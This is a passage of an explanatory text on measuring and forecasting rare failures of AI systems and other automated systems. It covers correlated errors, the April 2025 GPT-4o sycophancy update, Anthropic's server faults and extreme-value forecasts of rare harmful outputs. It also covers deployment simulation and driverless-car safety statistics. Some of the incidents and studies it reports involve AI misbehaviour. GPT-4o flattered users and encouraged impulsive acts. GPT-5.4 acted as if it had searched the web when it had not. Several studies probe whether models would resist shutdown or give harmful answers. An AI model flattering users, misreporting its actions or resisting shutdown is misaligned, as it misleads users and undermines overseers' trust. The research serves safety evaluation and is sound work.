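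Better estimates would have to start with a random sample of real conversations, which clinicians could read the way ophthalmologists re-read photographs in India. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's editors that they had no data on real use. OpenAI has the conversations, but most probably end before the user decides whether to go to hospital. Researchers would therefore also need to contact users or, with their consent, check their medical records.

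## Faults that reach every user at once

When one model advises a million patients, a mistake in how it handles a type of case can recur in every case of that type. If a thousand doctors split those patients evenly, one doctor's bad habit would affect only about a thousand of them. If ChatGPT Health underestimated asthma attacks in ordinary use as consistently as it did in the Mount Sinai test, nearly everyone who described an attack like the one in the test would get the same bad advice. Such errors are called correlated failures because they occur together when many cases depend on the same model, software or data.

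### How correlation changes the error count

Correlation leaves the expected number of errors at n × p but changes how far the actual number is likely to stray from it. The variance of the error count, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between any two cases. The part in square brackets is the design effect from the Kenyan trial, applied to every case the model handles instead of one clinician's patients.

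With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a million cases, the expected number of errors is 100. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is 10 and the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. Even a correlation (r) of 0.0001 between errors in any two cases makes the variance about 101 times as large, which raises the standard deviation to about 100. When errors are this rare, that correlation means that one error doubles the chance of an error in any other given case, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

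Faults that come and go with software changes produce this kind of correlation. Each service below handles a million cases a week and averages 100 errors:

| Weekly error rate | r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 every week | 0 | 10 |
| Zero in half of weeks, 2 in 10,000 in the rest | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Zero in 99 weeks out of 100, 1 in 100 in the other | 0.01 | 1,000 |

In the last row, a tester who checks a million cases in one randomly chosen week has a 99% chance of finding no errors. The rule of three would then put the error rate below 3 in a million, but the long-run rate is about 33 times that limit. Checking more cases in the same week would not help, because they all depend on the same version of the software.

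Suppose instead that 1,000 doctors handle 1,000 cases each. If r is 0.0001 between patients of the same doctor and zero between patients of different doctors, the standard deviation is only 10.5. Real doctors are less independent than that. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people also make correlated errors because they share culture, biases and sources of information. Even a correlation of 0.00001 between patients of different doctors would raise the standard deviation to 33, which is still only a third of the figure for the single model.

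The number of errors can still be predictable when a model has a consistent fault. If the model always fails on a kind of case that occurs once in 10,000, and the mix of patients stays the same, it will make about 100 errors per million cases. But those errors will always affect the same kind of patient, and a second hospital that uses the model will repeat the first one's mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

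On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

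The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Its scores on stored test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one, seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

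Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than these impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the decision worse, because it would have shown with more certainty that users liked the update. OpenAI had chosen the wrong measure. The company said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up can record that a person enjoyed a flattering answer, but not whether they later regretted acting on it.

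By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

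### Three faults in Claude's servers

A fault can also arise in the computers that run a model, even when the model itself has not changed. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Claude, a family of models made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Cause | Effect | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
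| Misrouting | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
| Corrupted text | A wrong setting made unlikely words probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | New code exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's TPU chips | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | From late August; withdrawn on 4 and 12 September |

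Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the misrouting, where it was 0.8% at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected. The share was lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

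A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. In early September Anthropic told users that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4, in a notice that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. According to the later account, about 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. The chances were not independent, however, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

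Anthropic says its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fall in average accuracy may also have been too small to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when the question goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the average falls to 79.92%. By the sample-size formula in the Kenya section, testers would need to run about 3.9 million questions on each of two systems, one faulty and one sound, for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% were misrouted, they would need about 10,000 on each. A test that bypasses the servers used by the public would never detect misrouting. Anthropic has since said it will test continuously on the live service.

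Engineers were also slow to identify the causes from user reports. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list the Opus 3 model as affected until 12 September.

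OpenAI noticed its fault within three days, whereas Anthropic's misrouting lasted about a month. Two incidents are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because a change that everybody sees is easier to recognise than poor answers scattered among good ones. Catching a universal fault quickly also matters more. For every million requests a day, misrouting at a steady 0.8% would have affected about 190,000 requests between 5 and 29 August. A fault in every request would affect more than that in under five hours.

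### What a trial release can catch

Both companies try changes on a small share of users before releasing them to everyone. Anthropic calls these users "canary" groups. Suppose a service answers 10 million questions a day and an update raises its rate of severe errors from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Engineers would need about 235,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the new version handles 1% of questions, collecting its answers takes between two and three days, during which the update causes about 24 extra severe errors. A full release would cause about 2,400 in the same time.

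That saving depends on somebody recognising and counting the errors. Some people in OpenAI's trial group received sycophantic answers, but the company was counting signs of approval rather than errors. The calculation also assumes that the trial group uses the system the same way everyone else does, and for long enough for the harm to appear.

A trial also tests a change only under the conditions present during the trial. Anthropic's traffic change was routine, and did damage only because the misrouting fault was already there. The faulty word selection arose in a similar way, according to the company. Its engineers had added a workaround for a known problem in December 2024. They removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding.

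### How a busy server changes an answer

The word-selection bug appeared only with some models and some batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size can change a model's answers even when there is no bug.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for each word it produces. To keep the chip fully used, the software divides these sums differently for small and large batches of requests. A user who sends the same question at a quiet hour and a busy one may therefore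 get slightly different probabilities for the next word.

These differences matter when two words are almost equally likely. Engineers often set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero so that it always picks the most probable one. People expect this setting to give the same answer every time, but a tiny rounding difference can change which word is most probable, and everything after that word may then change.

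*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, or pieces of words. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

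Both statements are true, so the 80 versions are not 80 substantively different answers. The test did not measure how often server load changes the substance of an answer. The risk is greatest where a model is close to evenly split between answers, as some were on the asthma case in the previous section.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had made little effort to optimise the fix, so later versions may be faster.

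The fix makes faults easier to investigate, though it does not make a model more accurate. Anthropic's engineers found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. They could not reproduce the word-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change from that model as a precaution.

### Is a second model an independent check?

An organisation that distrusts one model may ask another to check its answers. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do so, using existing results from two public rankings based on multiple-choice questions. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

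When two models in Helm, a ranking of 71 models, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33%. In a second ranking, of 349 models, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

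Any two well-informed test-takers would show some of this agreement, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But tempting mistakes are the ones a checker needs to catch, so this explanation gives little reason to trust a second model as a check on the first.

Suppose a model answers a million multiple-choice questions and gets 100,000 (10%) wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and a person reviews every disagreement. An error gets through only if both models choose the same wrong answer.

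| | Second model also wrong when the first is | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 10% | 33% | 3,300 |
| Independent errors, agreement as in Helm | 10% | 60% | 6,000 |
| Both models struggle with the same questions | 50% | 60% | 30,000 |

The 50% in the last row is an assumption. Even in that row, the second model is a useful check because it exposes 70,000 of the 100,000 errors. But a safety case based on the two models erring independently would understate the remaining errors ninefold. The organisation can avoid this by testing both models on cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's errors the second one misses.

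The same problem affects automated grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers, less accurate models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever that model had made a mistake. A developer who uses a weaker model to grade a stronger one may therefore see errors that do not exist and miss errors that both models make.

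Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to select a quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result shows that 20 employers may get little variety from using different models. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are more accurate, which on this evidence might make them more alike.

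### When a better shared system gives worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement.

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Suppose there are two equally good candidates and one poor one:

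| | Each firm's own list | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Poor candidate ranked first | 10% | 7% |
| Poor candidate ranked second | 40% | 30.5% |
| Poor candidate ranked last | 50% | 62.5% |
| Chance that a firm hires the poor candidate | 37% | 37.5% |

With a shared list, the firms hire its top two candidates, so one firm hires the poor candidate if the algorithm ranks that person first or second. With separate lists, the second firm to hire makes a fresh judgement, which may correct a mistake that would remain in a shared list. In this example, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and together do slightly worse than with separate lists.

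The difference is only half a percentage point and would disappear if the algorithm were a little more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, but not that it is common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later analysis of a hiring market, concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

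The theorem does not apply directly to diagnosis, because one hospital's correct diagnosis does not leave the next hospital with a worse choice, but a fresh judgement is still valuable. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists healthcare among the fields where shared systems are increasingly common, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own. A patient who seeks a second opinion may therefore get it from the same model.

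Raghavan has since joined Hedden in partly defending shared systems. They argue that a single system can combine the judgements of many. In their simulations of hiring, an algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimate chose slightly better candidates than the firms did individually, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. They admit that building and maintaining the separate estimates may cost too much in practice. They also find that people who share all their information can settle on a worse option too early, because nobody keeps trying the alternatives. If every hospital followed one model's choice of drug, doctors might never learn that another drug worked better.

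### Correcting a fault everywhere at once

Central control also lets developers repair faults faster than any medical authority could change the habits of thousands of doctors. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend on one system rather than on how many interact. OpenAI softened its faulty update overnight by changing one set of instructions, then took about a day to restore the old version for its users.

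A company can repair a fault quickly only if it still controls the software. Many healthcare organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model long after Epic released a better one. Even Anthropic, which runs its own servers, began rolling out the routing fix on 4 September and did not finish until 16 September, or 18 September on Amazon's platform.

A repair can also spread a new fault as widely as the old one. Code meant to fix an earlier problem exposed Anthropic's word-selection bug. Engineers therefore have to weigh the harm from each additional hour of a known fault against the risk of releasing a hurried fix to everyone. Keeping the previous version ready makes that choice easier, because engineers already know how it behaves in use.

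## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A trial release can reveal only the failures that its few users happen to encounter. In 2025 Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rarer failures. They test 100 to 1,000 queries, measure how close each comes to causing a failure, and extrapolate to the far larger number of queries that the model will handle in use.

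### The elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model produces a specified unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. Testers can estimate it by giving the model the same query many times. If they ask a chatbot for a drug's dose 10,000 times in the same words, and three answers give ten times the correct dose, the elicitation probability is about 0.03%.

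A query that fails once in 100 runs and one that fails once in a billion will both probably pass a test that runs each query once. Their elicitation probabilities (the chance that a single run fails) distinguish them even when the test shows no failure. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The risk is rising quickly as the set grows, so a million queries will probably include some that are much more likely to fail.

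Measuring a probability of 1 in a million by repetition would take millions of runs for each query. But a language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next. A tester can multiply the probabilities of the words in a particular wrong answer, such as "give 50 mg" when the right dose is 5 mg, to work out in one pass how likely the model is to write it. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments, but it understates the risk because it ignores other wordings of the same mistake.

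### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw test queries at random from the population the model will face, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share of all queries that would score higher. This share is the survival probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
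4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of their survival probabilities.
5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The double logarithm spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so extending the line never gives a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values, provides the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which each equal step up in score divides the share of queries above that score by the same factor, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line.

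Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The fitted line, with slope a and intercept b, gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints log n − b here, which is probably a mistake because it does not follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign. The score Q converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

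In the drug-dose example, two points determine the line. The top query in 100 has a score of −2.63 and a log survival probability of −4.61. For the top query in 1,000, these values are −2.22 and −6.91. The slope is therefore about −5.68 and the intercept about −19.5. For a million queries, log n is 13.8, so Q is about −1.00 and p is about 6.5%. With the minus sign, the formula would put the top query in 1,000 at 99%, although the testers measured it at 1 in 10,000.

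The same forecast is easier to follow in powers of ten. The exponent went from −6 to −4 when the number of queries rose tenfold, so it shrank by a third. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

| Queries | Power of ten | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
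| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

### One bad query or many slightly risky ones

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The last column continues the drug-dose example, assuming the line holds for all queries.

| Quantity | Meaning | Drug-dose example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | 6.5% for a million queries |
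| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold | 1 in 2.6 million for a threshold of 10% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once | About 74% for a million queries |

Worst-query risk matters most when someone can find the most hazardous query and repeat it until the model fails. Aggregate risk is the better guide when a million people each ask one question. In the example, aggregate risk is much higher than worst-query risk because many slightly risky queries add up, and the ten most hazardous queries account for only about a quarter of the expected failures.

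The expected number of wrong doses in a million answers is about 1.3. By the rule of three, 1,000 answers without a wrong dose would only show, with 95% confidence, that the number is below about 3,000. This forecast is more precise because it uses how close each query came to failing, but it depends on a line continuing to hold a thousand times beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

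For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated sets of queries seeking harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They measured the elicitation probabilities for several Claude models, then split the queries at random into small tests and larger simulated deployments. The tests had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployments for worst-query risk had 10,000 to 90,000.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the typical factor by which each kind of forecast missed, calculated from the average errors on a logarithmic scale:

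| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from tests of 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

The baseline does badly because its curve mainly describes ordinary queries, which say little about the most hazardous ones.

The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% of the baseline's. But some forecasts were very far off. If the 72% within a factor of ten and the typical miss, a factor of 47, describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. A forecast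 of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million is a thousandfold miss, but it would rarely change a decision about 90,000 queries.

Larger tests helped. Going from 100 test queries to 1,000 cut the typical miss in worst-query risk nearly fivefold.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to what developers want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term, regardless of the other wording. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about three for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When a deployment query produced the term more than half the time but no test query did, the forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

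The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for fields such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, the model may behave differently on real tasks than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

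In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger set of at most 100,000 different generated queries, though the researchers reused some to simulate up to 500,000. They chose this size because they needed the true answer for comparison, and measuring it for billions of queries would have been too expensive. They expect the method to work for that many queries but have not shown that it does.

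### When the line is wrong

The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same population as the queries a model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecast under distribution shift. People who want to misuse a model change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve.

Even a random sample from the right population can be too small to contain an important kind of query. Suppose 1 in 10,000 questions about doses gives the patient's weight in pounds, and the chatbot often reads the figure as kilograms. A million questions would include about 100 of these, but a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none. The test's ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary questions, and the line through them could badly underestimate the risk.

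The scores may also depart from the line as queries become rarer. The forecast is too low if they rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set of 2,300 prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

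That result is a serious warning, because most of the 2025 forecasts had overestimated worst-query risk. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the standard way of placing the ten points on the graph usually pushes forecasts upwards, which may explain the overestimates. A tail that bends the other way, or a rare kind of query missing from the test, can easily cancel this upward bias.

Chance also affects the forecast, because the line is fitted to only ten queries. In the drug-dose example, if the top query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.4%. With 1 in 3,000, it would rise to 21%. Jones and colleagues' method does not yet give a margin of uncertainty for its forecasts, but they suggest adding one.

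Finally, testers who measure elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling usually need software to recognise failures. If that software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 correct doses, every query will appear to have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%. This will hide the real differences between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and make the slope of the line meaningless. Missing half of all failures at random does less damage, lowering the forecast from 6.5% to about 4.3%, but software that always misses the same kind of failure could hide it altogether.

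### Making rare failures easier to sample

Testers could avoid relying on a single wording if they had a cheaper way to measure small probabilities. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a way to do it. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

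weight = probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the altered copy

The estimated elicitation probability is the sum of the failed answers' weights divided by the number of sampled answers. Suppose the original chatbot gives one particular wrong dose in 1 of 10,000 answers and the altered copy gives it in half of its answers. Each wrong answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 sampled answers are wrong, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original chatbot instead, there would be a 95% chance that none of them gave the wrong dose.

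Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show that running each request once can miss many failures. On 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it wrote its most probable reply once. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

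Small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The elicitation probability of one query is therefore a poor guide to that of the same request worded differently. A test set needs phrasing as varied as real users' will be.

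They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was much easier than what Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would usually have put versions of the same request in both. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

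Other researchers estimate the chance of rare failures in stages. A chance of 1 in a million equals six successive chances of 1 in 10. A program can keep the tenth of inputs that come closest to failure, generate variations of those, keep the closest tenth again, and so on, then multiply the shares kept at each stage to estimate the chance of failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study extremely long or repetitive answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' replies and can work with as few as 200. But a formula generated the prompts, and the estimates changed considerably with the formula. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often failures happen in use.

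A method that searches for rare failures can also return an estimate of exactly zero because it found none. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found this problem in importance sampling that searches for hazardous inputs, when the true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They propose a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The ranking of methods changed with the penalty, and the method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily. They tested only very small models, with one to four layers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers related tools for studying what rare outputs look like and how often they occur, but its experiments concern the readability of a small model's writing, not safety.

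### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum try to train the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the worst scores in the larger set from the smaller one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

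The researchers tried this on two artificial tasks, which they designed so that a small test would usually miss a rare, hazardous kind of input. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. In a gridworld, a program had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new inputs. "Calibration" means correcting the forecast with a formula learned from past errors.

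| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for better forecasts | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for better forecasts, with calibration | About 75 | 52 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk or improve performance | Under 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training, with calibration | Under 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | Under 6 | 6 |

A sixtyfold fall in squared error means the error itself shrank about eightfold. But in the password game, the highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level a leak would never occur in any deployment, so a precise forecast has little practical use.

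A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is a better test of the idea. It cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halved the error itself. It improved the forecast on 33 of the 40 WildChat test sets.

A model trained to be predictable can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by ignoring adjustments that would raise an input's risk score, or by penalising any rise in the score above its original level. In their first attempts on the toxic prompts, the training also ruined the models' ordinary replies, so they had to change how they protected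 those replies.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems probably have. The risk scores for the language models covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could in theory have scored lower while still revealing the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. Developers who use the method must also measure risk on a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it saves effort mainly when they later need many forecasts from small tests.

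### Forecasts checked against real use

Neither the 2025 paper nor the follow-up studies above compare an extreme-value forecast with failures counted in a real deployment. OpenAI has made that comparison for a simpler method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted unwanted behaviour in the new answers. OpenAI explains that it can repeat the same measurements on real conversations after the new model's release.

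The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could also use its existing tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

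For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, but the rate in use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering could reduce. The same graders produced the forecasts and the later measurements, so any failure they consistently overlook would be missing from both.

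Counting is also likely to miss the rarest failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 29 of every million answers. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations. Williams and colleagues list Jones and colleagues' method among those that might help with such cases. OpenAI could test that method by making extreme-value forecasts from a small sample of its conversations and checking them against the rest.

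The follow-up studies do not cover medical diagnosis either. Schwarzer and Niekum believe their gridworld was the first use of the method outside language models. An eye-screening program would need a different score, because it usually gives the same answer each time it reads the same image. For patients known to be sick, researchers could use the program's calculated probability of disease, which shows how close it came to clearing them.

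The audit in India included 146 patients with severe retinopathy, while the programme had referred at least 22,200, about 150 times as many. That ratio is within the range of 10 to 900 that Jones and colleagues tested for worst-query risk. But the 146 patients might not include anyone with a rare eye condition that hides the damage, or anyone photographed with a faulty camera. Researchers would have to add such cases deliberately before trusting a line fitted to the ten nearest misses.

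## Driverless cars: measuring safety by distance driven

A large fleet of driverless taxis drives so many miles that people can count many of its failures instead of forecasting them. Crashes are also easier to notice than a missed cancer or a chatbot's bad advice. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to compare the taxis' injury rate with that of human drivers, but not yet their death rate.

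### The distance needed without a death

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. For the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the number of miles they would need to drive without a death:

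n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Even safe cars could easily fail this test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. After one death, the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

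### Why an improvement is harder to show

Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 275 million miles, one would expect 2.4 deaths instead of three, and nobody could detect that difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance needed as

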